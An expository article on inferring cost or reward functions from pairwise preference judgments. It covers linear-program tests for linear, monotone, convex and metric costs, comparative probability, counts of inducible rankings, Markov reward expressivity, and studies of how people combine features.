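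A single judgment can rule out a linear cost with non-negative weights. For example, a preference for 2 units of each surface over 1 unit of each has the difference vector (−1, −1), which no non-negative weights fit. In the park example, the night-time judgment, with difference vector (0, −1), is also enough by itself to rule out such a cost. A program can find these cases before any optimisation by looking for difference vectors without a positive component.

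In the opposite case, the preferred item has no feature larger than the other item's, and Kingston and Egerstedt say that it *linearly dominates* the other. Non-negative weights can't give it a higher cost, so they drop the judgment from the problem. This is safe if ties are acceptable. If the inequalities are strict, it is safe only if every component of the difference vector is positive or the designer requires every weight to be positive. For example, (0, 0) dominates (0, 1), but the two have the same cost if the second weight is zero.

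Whether non-negative weights make sense depends on the features. More distance on a rough surface presumably never improves a delivery, but it isn't obvious whether a higher hue value makes an apple better or worse. If the direction of a feature's effect is in doubt, one can enter the feature twice, once with its sign reversed. Its net weight is then the difference between two non-negative weights, which can be positive or negative.

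### When ties hide the contradiction

The park example has no linear fit, but it has a solution under the relaxed rule of Kingston and Egerstedt, which requires only $\rho \cdot v \ge 0$. The daytime judgment requires $\rho_2 \ge 0$ and the night-time judgment requires $\rho_2 \le 0$, so $\rho_2 = 0$. Because the weights must add up to 1, $\rho_1 = 1$. These weights give both daytime routes a cost of 0 and both night-time routes a cost of 1, so they can't determine which route to take in either case.

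Making the weights add up to 1 excludes the empty answer in which every weight is zero, but not this one. With non-negative weights that add up to 1, the relaxed problem has no solution only if some non-negative combination of the difference vectors is negative in *every* component. A single feature that never differs within a pair, like the time of day here, guarantees a solution, because a program can put all the weight on it. Entering a feature twice with opposite signs also guarantees one, because equal weights on the two copies cancel and tie every item.

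For the nine apples, the relaxed problem could have failed only if some combination had been negative in all fifteen measurements. The program returned weights on five of the measurements, the largest on the amount of green and on width (0.28 each). Because the test was so hard to fail, these weights are only slight evidence that people judge an apple's likeness to an orange by a weighted sum.

The remedy is to make the cost gap part of the problem. Instead of asking for any weights that satisfy the inequalities, one solves

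$$\max_{\rho,\, t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho \cdot v_i \ge t \ \text{ for every judgment } i, \qquad -1 \le \rho_j \le 1 \ \text{ for every feature } j.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of judgments. The best $t$ is the largest margin that any weights within the bounds achieve, and a linear cost fits if and only if this margin is positive. If the weights must be non-negative, the constraints $\rho_j \ge 0$ and $\rho_1 + \dots + \rho_q = 1$ replace the bounds.

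For the first two judgments about grass and gravel, the best weights are (1, 1) and the margin is 1. With all three judgments the margin is 0, and the program cannot do better than setting both weights to zero. In the park example with non-negative weights, the program still returns (1, 0), but now with a margin of 0, which shows that the answer is a tie.

Ge and colleagues use a variant that leaves the weights unbounded and requires $\rho \cdot v_i \ge 1$ for every judgment. It gives the same result, because one can scale any weights that fit strictly until the smallest gap reaches 1. Fixing both the size of the weights and the size of the gap doesn't work as a test. For example, a linear cost fits the first two judgments about grass and gravel, but no weights between −1 and 1 give them a gap of 2. Nasipuri and colleagues use bounded weights with a fixed gap, and they prove that their method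 reports a departure from linearity whenever the gap exceeds the best margin, even if a linear reward fits.

The size of the margin depends on the units of the features. Measuring gravel in metres instead of kilometres changes the size of the margin but not whether it is positive.

Software that solves the program usually also returns one multiplier for each judgment. When no fit exists, these are the multipliers of Gordan's theorem, or of Ville's if the weights are non-negative. They are worth keeping because a computed margin of 0.0000001 may be a real fit or a rounding error, and exact arithmetic can decide which. If the multipliers are converted to whole numbers and the difference vectors, each multiplied by its own number, sum to exactly zero, then no linear cost fits. Anyone can check this sum without trusting the software.

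### The same problem in the measurement of belief

The same difficulty arose in probability theory long before anyone fitted costs to robot motions. Bruno de Finetti, who regarded probability as a personal degree of belief, wanted to derive it from judgments that one event is more likely than another. *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005) describes how de Finetti returned to the question in 1949, after the mathematician George Polya had argued that numbers should play little part in describing belief.

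Exactly one of a set of basic outcomes will happen, and an event is any subset of them. Each event has one feature per outcome, equal to 1 if the event includes the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The event's probability is a weighted sum of these features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Kingston and Egerstedt put the same restrictions on a linear cost, except that a lower score there means "better", while a higher score here means "more likely".

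De Finetti conjectured that if a person's ranking of all the events by likelihood meets a few conditions, some assignment of probabilities must agree with it. The ranking has to be transitive and put the certain event above the uncertain ones and the impossible event below them. The remaining condition, *quasi-additivity*, is that adding the same new outcomes to two events doesn't change their order. If rain is more likely than snow, then "rain or fog" must be more likely than "snow or fog", provided that fog can't occur with either.

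Quasi-additivity is the simplest *cancellation condition*, so called because whatever the two sides share cancels. The person in the park example violates its counterpart for costs. Both routes are in daylight in one judgment and in darkness in the other. Under a linear cost, what the routes share can't affect which one is preferred, but the person's preference reverses.

The conjecture was false. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg constructed a ranking of all 32 events that one can form from five outcomes, $a$ to $e$. It has no cycle and meets all of de Finetti's conditions, but no probabilities agree with it. Snow lists four of its comparisons:

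| More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|
| $a$, $c$ or $d$ | $b$ or $e$ |
| $a$ or $e$ | $c$ or $d$ |
| $b$ or $c$ | $a$ or $d$ |
| $d$ | $a$ or $c$ |

Outcomes $a$, $c$ and $d$ each appear twice in each column, and $b$ and $e$ each appear once. If probabilities agreed with the ranking, adding the four inequalities would make $2p(a) + p(b) + 2p(c) + 2p(d) + p(e)$ greater than itself. This is a contradiction of the kind in Gordan's theorem, with all four multipliers equal to 1. Unlike the park example, it arises in a complete ranking that obeys quasi-additivity everywhere, so checking for reversed preferences between pairs that share something wouldn't have found it.

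Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing conditions, which Dana Scott restated in terms of linear algebra in 1964. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) explains the main one. It applies to any two lists of events that have the same length, where each outcome belongs to the same number of events in both lists. If the person judges every event in the first list to be at most as likely as its partner in the second, they must judge the two events in each pair equally likely. Probabilities that match the person's judgments exist if and only if this condition holds and the person can compare any two events, judges no event less likely than the impossible one, and judges the certain event more likely than the impossible one.

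Lists of every length give separate conditions, so *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes these conditions as an infinite list of axioms. For any particular finite set of outcomes, finitely many are enough, because there are only finitely many difference vectors and a smallest contradictory set of them has just one combination of multipliers, up to a common factor. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) notes that Scott's proof relies on separating sets by a hyperplane. The proof of Gordan's theorem above also does this, using the point closest to the origin.

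Scott gave no reason why a sensible person's beliefs should respect such counts, but Snow does. Suppose someone has to choose one event from each of the four pairs above and wants as many of the chosen events as possible to come true. The person chooses the left-hand column and expects it to do better than the right. But if $a$ happens, two events in each column come true, and if $b$ happens, one event in each column does. The columns do equally well whatever the outcome, so the expectation was mistaken.

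This argument works because the aim is to maximise a count, and counts add up. People judging routes have no similar reason to add up the features. Snow points out that even beliefs have a reputable alternative, called possibility, which ranks an event by its most plausible outcome alone and violates quasi-additivity. The equivalent for routes is someone who considers only the worst hazard. They prefer a stretch of gravel to a steep kerb, but rate the two routes equally bad when a dangerous crossing is added to each. No linear cost fits both answers, because the preference requires a higher weight on the kerb than on the gravel, and the tie requires equal weights. A cost equal to the worst hazard on the route fits both exactly.

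## What linear costs cannot express, and what richer costs can

No linear cost describes a person who looks only at the worst hazard on a route, and the same is true of many other possible judges. In *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, Cover (1967) gives the example of an art judge who scores paintings on a few attributes and ranks them by a weighted average, and counts how many rankings the judge can produce by changing the weights.

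With one attribute, a linear cost can produce only two rankings, because only the sign of the weight matters. With two attributes, the paintings are points in a plane, the weights set a direction, and the ranking is the order of the points along it. As the direction turns through a full circle, each pair of paintings swaps places twice, when the direction is perpendicular to the line joining them. With $n$ paintings there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a full turn produces $n(n-1)$ rankings. For ten paintings, that is 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

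This assumes that no two changes happen at once, so no three points may lie on a line and no two of the lines joining pairs of points may be parallel. Cover's definition of "general position" omits the condition on parallel lines, but it is necessary, since the corners of a square allow only 8 rankings instead of 12.

For $n$ items in general position with $d$ features, Cover's rule for the number of rankings $Q(n,d)$ is

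$$Q(n+1, d) = Q(n, d) + n\,Q(n, d-1), \qquad Q(2, d) = Q(n, 1) = 2.$$

A new item forms $n$ new pairs with the old items. For each new pair, the weights that give both items the same cost form a flat surface one dimension smaller than the space of weights. The old pairs divide this surface into $Q(n, d-1)$ pieces. Each piece splits a region of weights that gave one ranking into two regions that give different rankings.

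For ten items, Cover's rule gives 1,742 rankings with three features and 128,288 with five, which is 3.5 per cent of all possible rankings. With $n-1$ features for $n$ items, a linear cost can produce every ranking, but with 100 items it still needs 95 features to produce half of them. Ten items with eight features allow 80 per cent of the rankings, so Nasipuri and colleagues are too pessimistic when they state that most rankings are unavailable as soon as the items outnumber the features by more than one. But people usually judge far more items than there are features. Ge and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of features, the number of rankings a linear cost can produce grows only as a power of the number of items, while the number of all rankings grows much faster.

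A linear cost with few features can produce only a small share of the possible rankings, so a fit can be strong evidence. A random ranking of ten items has a 1 in 40,320 chance of agreeing with some linear cost in two features, but with nine features it always agrees with one.

The positions of the items also determine which rankings a linear cost can't produce. Cover compares four points at the corners of a quadrilateral with three at the corners of a triangle and one inside it. Both arrangements allow 12 of the 24 rankings, but in the triangle no weights can put the inner point first or last. A linear cost therefore can't describe somebody whose favourite is a compromise between the other items.

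### Transformed and combined features

The simplest remedy is to compute new features from the old ones. The cost stays linear in the longer list of features, so Gordan's theorem still gives the condition for a fit to exist. In the example of the park by day and the lit street by night, one feature was 1 at night and the other was 1 for the street. Their product can be a third feature, which is 1 only for the street at night. With weights of 0, 1 and −2, the park has a cost of 0 at both times, and the street has a cost of 1 by day and −1 at night, which fits both judgments.

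Five independent features have 15 squares and products, for a total of 20 features. By Cover's rule, a linear cost in 20 features can produce every ranking of 21 items in general position, so a fit to 21 or fewer routes would show only that the judgments contained no cycles.

A more cautious step is to transform each feature separately and add the results. This *additive* cost can represent thresholds and diminishing effects, but not interactions between features. It cannot fit the judgments if one can list some of them, perhaps with repeats, so that every value of every feature occurs equally often among the preferred and the rejected items. The two park judgments form such a list, since day, night, park and street each occur once on each side, so no additive cost can fit both.

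The same can happen when more of every feature is better. Suppose a guest rates hotels from 1 to 3 stars for location and for service, and makes these choices:

| Preferred (location, service) | Rejected (location, service) |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

The guest never picks a hotel that is worse on both criteria, and the judgments contain no cycle. But for each criterion, every star rating appears once in each column, so the two columns have the same total under any additive cost.

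Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction for each item to a linear reward. Large enough corrections can produce any ranking, but a correction gives no information about an item that nobody has judged. The method therefore minimizes the sum of the corrections, which serves as a measure of how far the judgments are from linear.

### Monotone and convex costs

Sometimes a designer knows only the direction of each feature's effect. A *monotone* cost never falls when one feature increases and the others stay the same. To test whether such a cost fits the judgments, we merge items that share a feature vector, then add an arrow to the judgment graph from $a$ to $b$ whenever no feature of $a$ is larger than the same feature of $b$ and at least one is smaller. A monotone cost fits if and only if the enlarged graph has no cycle.

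The added arrows can't form a cycle by themselves, because the sum of the features rises along each of them. Any cycle therefore contains a judgment, and a cost that rises along that judgment must fall elsewhere on the cycle. If there is no cycle, one can number the items 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that every arrow points to a higher number, and use the numbers as costs. An unjudged item then gets the highest cost among the judged items that don't exceed it on any feature, or 0 if there are none.

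Suppose a person prefers 2 units of gravel to 1 of grass, and 2 units of grass to 1 of gravel. These two judgments have no route in common, so they don't form a cycle by themselves. But the test adds an arrow from 1 unit of grass to 2 units of grass, and another from 1 unit of gravel to 2 units of gravel, which completes a cycle through all four routes. No monotone cost can therefore fit these judgments, including any linear cost with non-negative weights.

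In other cases monotone costs allow almost any preferences. Suppose the robot's owner prefers a route with 2 units of grass and 2 of gravel to a route with 4 units of grass, and also to one with 4 units of gravel, because each surface causes more trouble the longer the robot stays on it. No linear cost fits these preferences, because it would put the mixed route's cost halfway between the other two. Some monotone cost does fit them, but another fits an owner who prefers both unmixed routes to the mixed one.

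*Convex* costs can distinguish these owners. Under a convex cost, a weighted average of points never costs more than the same weighted average of their costs. The mixed route, which lies between the other two, can therefore be better than both but not worse than both. A convex cost can produce a ranking if and only if no item's feature vector is a weighted average of the feature vectors of items ranked above it. The condition is necessary because a weighted average of items never costs more than the item with the highest cost among them. It is sufficient because we can build the cost one item at a time, from best to worst. For each new item, some linear function (with a constant) is positive there and at most zero at every better item. Adding a large enough multiple of that function's positive part gives the new item the highest cost so far, leaves the earlier items' costs unchanged, and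 keeps the sum convex.

This also gives a test for judgments that don't determine a full ranking. Among the items that remain, find one that beats none of the others and is not a weighted average of them, rank it last, and remove it. If this continues until no items are left, a convex cost fits. If at some point no such item exists, none does. A linear program can find the cost directly. It looks for a cost $J_i$ and a list of slopes $g_i$ for each item such that

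$$J_j \ge J_i + g_i \cdot (\varphi_j - \varphi_i) \quad \text{for all items } i \text{ and } j,$$

and such that the rejected item in each judgment costs at least 1 more than the preferred one.

Inequalities of this form appear in economics, in a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 about the preferences shoppers reveal through their purchases. Suppose a shopper buys one loaf and two bottles of milk when a loaf costs 1 and a bottle costs 2, then buys two loaves and one bottle after the prices have swapped. Both times the shopper pays 5 while the other basket costs 4, so each basket appears better than the other. No utility function that rises with every good can account for this. Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases contains no such cycle, a continuous, increasing and concave utility function accounts for it. (Concave utility is the equivalent of convex cost, since higher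 utility is better.) The prices give the direction of the utility function's slope at each basket, so only the size of each slope is unknown.

Purchases at fixed prices can therefore never refute concavity on its own. A shopper who dislikes mixtures never buys one, so the purchases don't show how much the shopper dislikes them. Pairwise judgments reveal more because an experimenter can ask the owner to compare the mixed route with another.

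### Distance from an ideal item

People often describe an option as close to what they want or far from perfect. Kingston and Egerstedt turn this into a *metric cost*, which is the distance from an item's feature vector to that of an ideal item $\bar{x}$. The experimenters don't know the ideal item, and it need not be among the items they show. If somebody prefers $a$ to $b$, then

$$\lVert \varphi(a) - \bar{x} \rVert^2 < \lVert \varphi(b) - \bar{x} \rVert^2.$$

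Multiplying out both sides and cancelling $\lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2$ leaves

$$\bigl(\varphi(b) - \varphi(a)\bigr) \cdot \bar{x} < \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lVert \varphi(b) \rVert^2 - \lVert \varphi(a) \rVert^2\bigr).$$

Each judgment therefore places the ideal item in a half-space, on the preferred item's side of the boundary midway between the two items. A metric cost fits if all these half-spaces have a point in common. Usually they share a whole region, so one needs a rule for choosing a point in it. If sweetness is the only feature, a preference for 4 over 1 puts the ideal above 2.5, and a preference for 5 over 9 puts it below 7. A linear cost can't fit both judgments, because the sweeter item is preferred in the first and the less sweet item in the second.

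The squared distance is also a linear cost in disguise. Since

$$\lVert \varphi - \bar{x} \rVert^2 = \lVert \varphi \rVert^2 - 2\bar{x} \cdot \varphi + \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

and the last term is the same for every item, it is enough to add the squared length $\lVert \varphi \rVert^2$ to the features, with a weight of 1, and to give the original features the weights $-2\bar{x}$. Cover used this to count rankings by distance. If the weight on the squared length is negative, the best item is the one farthest from some point, and if it is zero, the cost is an ordinary linear one.

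Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, describe the same problem as an election. Each candidate has a position on every issue, and a voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. They use a theorem by Good and Tideman that gives the largest possible number of rankings. For ten items it compares with the linear cost as follows:

| Features | Rankings from a linear cost | Rankings from a metric cost |
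|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 46 |
| 2 | 90 | 916 |
| 3 | 1,742 | 10,366 |
| 5 | 128,288 | 342,964 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |

A metric cost is thus much more flexible than a linear cost when there are few features, but it still rules out nearly every ranking. Unlike with a linear cost, whether a metric cost can fit the judgments may depend on the units. Measuring gravel in metres instead of kilometres makes differences in gravel count for more in the distance, which can make a fit possible or impossible.

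One could also learn the importance of each feature from the judgments. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Korlakai Vinayak, 2024) studies people who have different ideal items but share one unknown distance measure. With $d$ features, the distance has $d(d+1)/2$ unknown numbers and each person's ideal has $d$ more. The paper proves that if each person makes at most $d$ comparisons between items in generic positions, the answers contain no information about the distance, even with infinitely many people, because for any proposed distance some choice of ideal items explains every answer. This remains true if people also report exactly how much closer the better item is.

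### What the apple and amoeba experiments tested

Kingston and Egerstedt tried the linear cost on apples and the metric cost on motions. In the motion experiment, an audience of 25 people judged which of two computer-animated amoebas looked more like a recording of a person dancing the bhangra. This gave 20 judgments about 12 motions. Kingston and Egerstedt turned each motion into a video, blurred the frames, and used every pixel of every frame as a feature. Some ideal points satisfied all 20 judgments, and Kingston and Egerstedt took this as a sign that the metric assumption suited these motions.

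But the fit could hardly have failed. With so many features, any acyclic judgments have a linear fit if the weights can take either sign, and the same is true of a metric cost. Call $n$ items affinely independent if the $n-1$ vectors $\varphi_i - \varphi_1$ are linearly independent, which requires at least $n-1$ features. Choose any costs $c_1, \dots, c_n$. A squared distance reproduces them, up to a constant, if

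$$-2\bar{x} \cdot (\varphi_i - \varphi_1) = c_i - c_1 - \lVert \varphi_i \rVert^2 + \lVert \varphi_1 \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } i = 2, \dots, n.$$

These are $n-1$ independent equations, so they have a solution, and some metric cost fits any acyclic judgments about the items.

Twelve motions need only eleven dimensions to be affinely independent, and the videos had far more. Unless some of the videos happened to be affinely dependent, the fit shows only that the answers contained no cycle. A metric cost would also have fitted the opposite answers to all 20 questions.

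The region of possible ideal points was also unbounded. Kingston and Egerstedt explain that this happens when people want as much as possible of some quality instead of a particular amount. But with so many dimensions, it happens whatever people want, because some linear cost with weights $\rho$ fits the judgments, and moving the ideal point any distance in the direction $-\rho$ keeps it inside every half-space. As the ideal point moves farther away, the metric cost approaches a linear one, so the experiment produced a direction instead of a best motion. That direction points most strongly towards motion 7 and away from motion 2. Kingston and Egerstedt acknowledge that it doesn't show what people liked about motion 7.

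In the apple experiment, only the ban on negative weights could have made the fit fail. The program gave the largest weights to green and width, followed by 0.20 to stem length, 0.19 to brightness, 0.05 to hue, and zero to the other ten of the 15 measurements. Kingston and Egerstedt conclude that green is the most important attribute in telling which apples look like an orange. The weights only weakly support this, because they depend on the units of each measurement, and because hue and brightness describe the same colours as the amount of green.

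The fitted cost may also produce ties among the judged pairs. Linear programming software usually returns a corner of the feasible set, where at least as many independent constraints hold with equality as there are weights, in this case 15. The ten zero weights account for ten of these constraints, and the requirement that the weights add up to 1 accounts for another. If the program returned a corner, at least four judgment constraints must also hold with equality, and the two apples in each of those pairs would have the same fitted cost.

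Fewer measurements would have made the test much harder. With only two per apple, a linear cost can produce at most 72 of the 362,880 possible rankings of nine apples.

### Rewards that add up over time

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. The reward at each step usually depends only on the current state and the chosen action, in which case researchers call it a *Markov reward*. It may be a very complicated function of the state. But the expected total for a way of behaving is

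$$\sum_{s,\,a} N(s,a)\, R(s,a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that this happens, with later steps usually counting for less. The total is therefore linear in the visits. The visit counts are the features of the behaviour, and the rewards are their weights.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks have no Markov reward for this reason. In one of their examples, an agent with two actions must choose a different one in each of two states. A delivery robot would face this task if it passed two crossings in turn, could use the left or right lane at each, and had an owner who wanted it to use different lanes at the two crossings to spread the wear on the road, but didn't care which came first. Let LR mean left at the first crossing and right at the second. Together,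 LR and RL make the same visits as LL and RR, since each pair uses each lane once at each crossing. The two pairs therefore have equal total rewards, so LR and RL can't both beat LL and RR. The same problem arises for an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Abel and colleagues also give a fast test for whether a suitable reward exists. It computes the visits for each relevant behaviour, then solves a linear program that maximises the gap between acceptable and unacceptable behaviours, much like the program for the margin of a linear cost. They applied the test to random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and that share grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike.

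The owner could fix the lane problem by adding the last lane used to the description of the state, just as adding a count of steps separated two routes that had looked identical. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that rewards with this kind of limited memory, called reward machines, can express an ordering of behaviours that no Markov reward can. The owner could also use several rewards at once. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), some combination of rewards can characterise any set of acceptable behaviours, provided that the behaviours involve no randomness.

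### How people combine features

Whether these limits matter depends on how people judge. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients and explained their choices. The patient descriptions listed years of life the patient would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

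Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear transformations. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only if it reached about five years, when they believed the danger of dying on dialysis became serious. An additive cost can represent both rules. Two participants said that child dependents matter only if the patient or the children are young, which requires an interaction.

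Other rules are incompatible with any cost function. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than three years, and consider these patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 18 | 1 |
| Z | 16 | 2 |

The rule prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because the years in each pair are close and it then goes by dependents. But it prefers X to Z, because their years differ by four. These preferences form a cycle because the weight the rule gives dependents is set by both patients in the pair. Adding features of individual patients cannot remove the cycle.

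The interviews rely on a small sample of people describing their own reasoning. Keswani and colleagues also chose two of the three comparisons because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them, and easier choices might have produced simpler rules. When participants saw descriptions of five decision strategies, many said that weighing the features and adding them up best matched their own approach, though they couldn't give exact weights.

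Larger data sets exist for ratings. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) used hundreds of thousands of Tripadvisor reviews in which travellers rated six aspects of a hotel, such as location and cleanliness, and the stay as a whole. Kitch and Shah predicted the overall rating with a weighted sum with non-negative weights and with a more flexible monotone function. The flexible function's prediction error was only 8 to 12 per cent lower. Much of the error is unavoidable, however, because travellers who agree on all six aspects still give different overall ratings. When Kitch and Shah subtracted the lowest error that any monotone function could have achieved on the test reviews, the flexible function's remaining error was 54 to 69 per cent lower than the weighted sum's. The weighted sum was nearly as good at predicting one traveller's rating but much worse at describing what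 travellers value on average.

Kitch and Shah found a similar pattern in 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. An extra point for soundness, presentation or contribution raised the overall rating by about 0.4 if the paper's other scores were low and by about 1.2 if they were high. They conclude that reviewers don't use a weighted sum.

A linear cost could still get comparisons right. If reviewers rated papers by squaring a weighted sum, an extra point would also be worth more on a strong paper, but the weighted sum would still put the papers in the right order. Comparisons depend only on the order, so some of the curvature in ratings has no effect on them. These functions also average over many people, so they may not describe any single reviewer's taste.

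Kitch and Shah prove that, with at least two criteria and at least three possible scores on each, there are monotone preferences for which every additive function ranks some fixed share of all pairs wrongly, even after any increasing transformation of the total. They also prove that, with four or more possible scores, the error in predicted ratings can stay above a fixed constant even when the function includes products of the criteria. Both theorems concern worst-case preferences, and neither gives the size of its constant. They show that richer formulas offer no guarantee, but the hotel reviews are better evidence of how much accuracy is lost in practice.

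### The case for linear costs

A linear cost needs little data. In simulations with two criteria, Kitch and Shah modeled an evaluator whose preference depends only on the lower of two weighted scores, which no weighted sum can match. With 1,000 ratings, the weighted sum had over 13 times the error of their flexible method. With 50 ratings, it had only 1.2 times the error, because their method had too little data to benefit from its flexibility.

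The difference grows with the number of criteria. The error bound that Kitch and Shah prove for monotone functions shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ ratings and $d$ criteria, so halving it with six criteria takes about 64 times as many ratings. If preferences really are linear, the error of a linear fit shrinks as $1/N$, so twice as many ratings halve it. Kitch and Shah's method therefore penalises a monotone function for its distance from the nearest linear one, and sets the penalty by testing on held-out ratings. When preferences are linear, this is almost as accurate as assuming linearity from the start.

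People can also read the weights. If a robot's cost function puts a weight of 5 on asphalt and 0.1 on paving, its owner can see at once whether that is what they meant. Keswani and colleagues mention this as one reason designers favour linear models for moral decisions, but they add that a readable model may still reach its answers differently from people.

The weights are easy to misread, though, when the true preference isn't linear. Suppose a panel gives a project a score of 1 if it is both novel and feasible, and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. Fit a weighted sum by least squares to a sample with ten projects that are only novel, one that is only feasible, and a few that are both. The fit gives feasibility ten times the weight of novelty, because the sample has ten times as many projects that scored 0 with novelty alone as with feasibility alone. Kitch and Shah prove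 that an uneven sample can even make the less important of two criteria appear more important.

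## Choosing among the costs that fit

Take again the person who prefers 1 unit of gravel to 2 units of grass, and 1 unit of grass to 2 units of gravel. The difference vectors are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Let both weights be positive and add up to 1, with $w$ on grass and $1-w$ on gravel. The cost fits if

$$2w-(1-w)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w+2(1-w)>0,$$

so $w$ can be anything between 1/3 and 2/3.

Some new pairs don't need a judge, because every cost that fits ranks them the same way. If one route has 1 unit less of each surface than another, preferring it gives the difference vector (1, 1). Its score is $w+(1-w)=1$ whatever the weights are, so the shorter route always has the lower cost. If the choice is between 1 unit of gravel and 1 unit of grass, preferring the gravel gives the difference vector (1, −1). Its score, $2w-1$, is positive if $w$ is above 1/2 and negative if it is below, so the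 costs that fit don't all rank this pair the same way.

The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the two judged difference vectors, so its score is the sum of two positive numbers. More generally, the judgments determine which route is preferred in any pair whose difference vector is a sum of non-negative multiples of the judged vectors. These difference vectors fill a 143-degree wedge with the judged vectors as its edges. Reversing the order of a pair reverses its difference vector, so the judgments also determine the pairs in the opposite wedge. If the differences between new routes pointed in all directions equally often, these two judgments would determine the preference in about four fifths of the pairs.

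### Keeping every cost that fits

The most cautious policy is to choose no single cost. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) calls a preference *necessary* if it holds under every cost that fits the judgments, and *possible* if it holds under at least one. In the example, the preference for the shorter route is necessary, while gravel over grass and grass over gravel are both possible.

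Classifying a pair under a linear cost takes two linear programs, which find the lowest and highest scores that the pair's difference vector can have within the feasible set. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) uses the same definitions and also solves linear programs for every pair of items.

Greco and colleagues use monotone additive costs. Before any judgments are made, one item is necessarily preferred to another only if it is at least as good on every feature. Each judgment that goes beyond this adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones. The person sees the necessary ranking as it grows and can add to it or object to part of it. Greco and colleagues argue that picking one function instead would either be arbitrary or require the person to interpret the shapes of the candidate functions, which most people find hard.

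A necessary preference depends on the assumed form of the cost. If the person's real preferences aren't additive, a conclusion that holds for every additive cost can still be wrong. A robot at a fork between grass and gravel also has to take one of them even if the costs that fit disagree, so in practice somebody usually picks a single cost.

### Picking one cost

Kingston and Egerstedt's 2009 rule minimises the lowest cost among the items shown by solving one linear program for each undefeated item. In the example, the undefeated items are the single unit of gravel and the single unit of grass. The gravel costs $1-w$, which is lowest at $w=2/3$, and the grass costs $w$, which is lowest at $w=1/3$. Both minimum values are 1/3, so both ends of the feasible set are optimal under the rule. At each end, one of the two judgments becomes a tie.

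The weights the rule selects can also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Suppose every route begins with the same extra unit of grass outside the depot. The difference vectors stay the same, but the gravel route now costs $w+(1-w)=1$ under any weights, and the grass route costs $2w$, which can fall to 2/3. The rule therefore selects $w=1/3$. In the apple experiment, moving the zero point of the hue scale could have changed the selected weights in the same way. Minimising the lowest cost makes more sense when zero has a meaning, as it does for the distance from an ideal item, and when one of the items shown is probably close to that ideal.

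Kingston and Egerstedt replaced the rule in *Motion Preference Learning*. Under a metric cost, each judgment confines the ideal item to one side of a boundary, and a point that crosses the boundary contradicts the judgment. They use a linear program to find the Chebyshev centre, which is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside all the boundaries. This point is farther from its nearest boundary than any other point that fits the judgments. In the earlier example with sweetness as the only feature, the judgments put the ideal between 2.5 and 7, so the centre is 4.75.

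The same program returns an answer even when no ideal item fits all the judgments. Suppose somebody prefers a sweetness of 4 to 1, and 1 to 2. The first judgment requires an ideal above 2.5, and the second requires one below 1.5. The program minimises the worst violation, so it returns 2, which misses each limit by 0.5 and contradicts both judgments. An ideal of 3 would contradict only the second judgment, but it would miss that limit by 1.5.

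If the feasible set has no outer limit, no largest ball exists, and Kingston and Egerstedt look for the best direction instead. This amounts to choosing a linear cost whose weights $\rho$ have length 1 and make the smallest value of

$$\frac{\rho\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

as large as possible. For the two judgments about grass and gravel, the result is equal weights.

A better-known method leaves out the division by $\lVert v_i\rVert$. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, fits a *ranking support vector machine* to the links that people click in search results. Without the allowance it makes for contradictory judgments, it solves

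$$\min_\rho \; \lVert\rho\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho\cdot v_i\ge 1 \ \text{ for every judgment } i.$$

This is the same as fixing the length of the weights and maximising the margin.

The two rules agree on the original example because both difference vectors have the same length. Suppose the second judgment had instead been for 2 units of grass over 4 of gravel, with the difference vector (−2, 4). This judgment allows the same weights as before, and dividing by length still gives 1/2 and 1/2. The maximum-margin rule now gives 5/9 on grass and 4/9 on gravel, so a unit of gravel has a lower cost than a unit of grass. The longer vector produces a larger cost gap at the same weights, so the rule can move the weights closer to the limit that vector sets.

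Each rule protects against a different error. With weights of length 1, $\rho\cdot v_i$ is how far the difference vector can shift before the predicted preference reverses, so a large margin protects against errors in measuring the items. Dividing by the length of $v_i$ gives how far the weights can shift, so a large value protects against errors in estimating the weights. Kingston and Egerstedt compared the methods on random points in a square and showed that each did better by its own standard. That comparison doesn't show which method predicts new judgments better.

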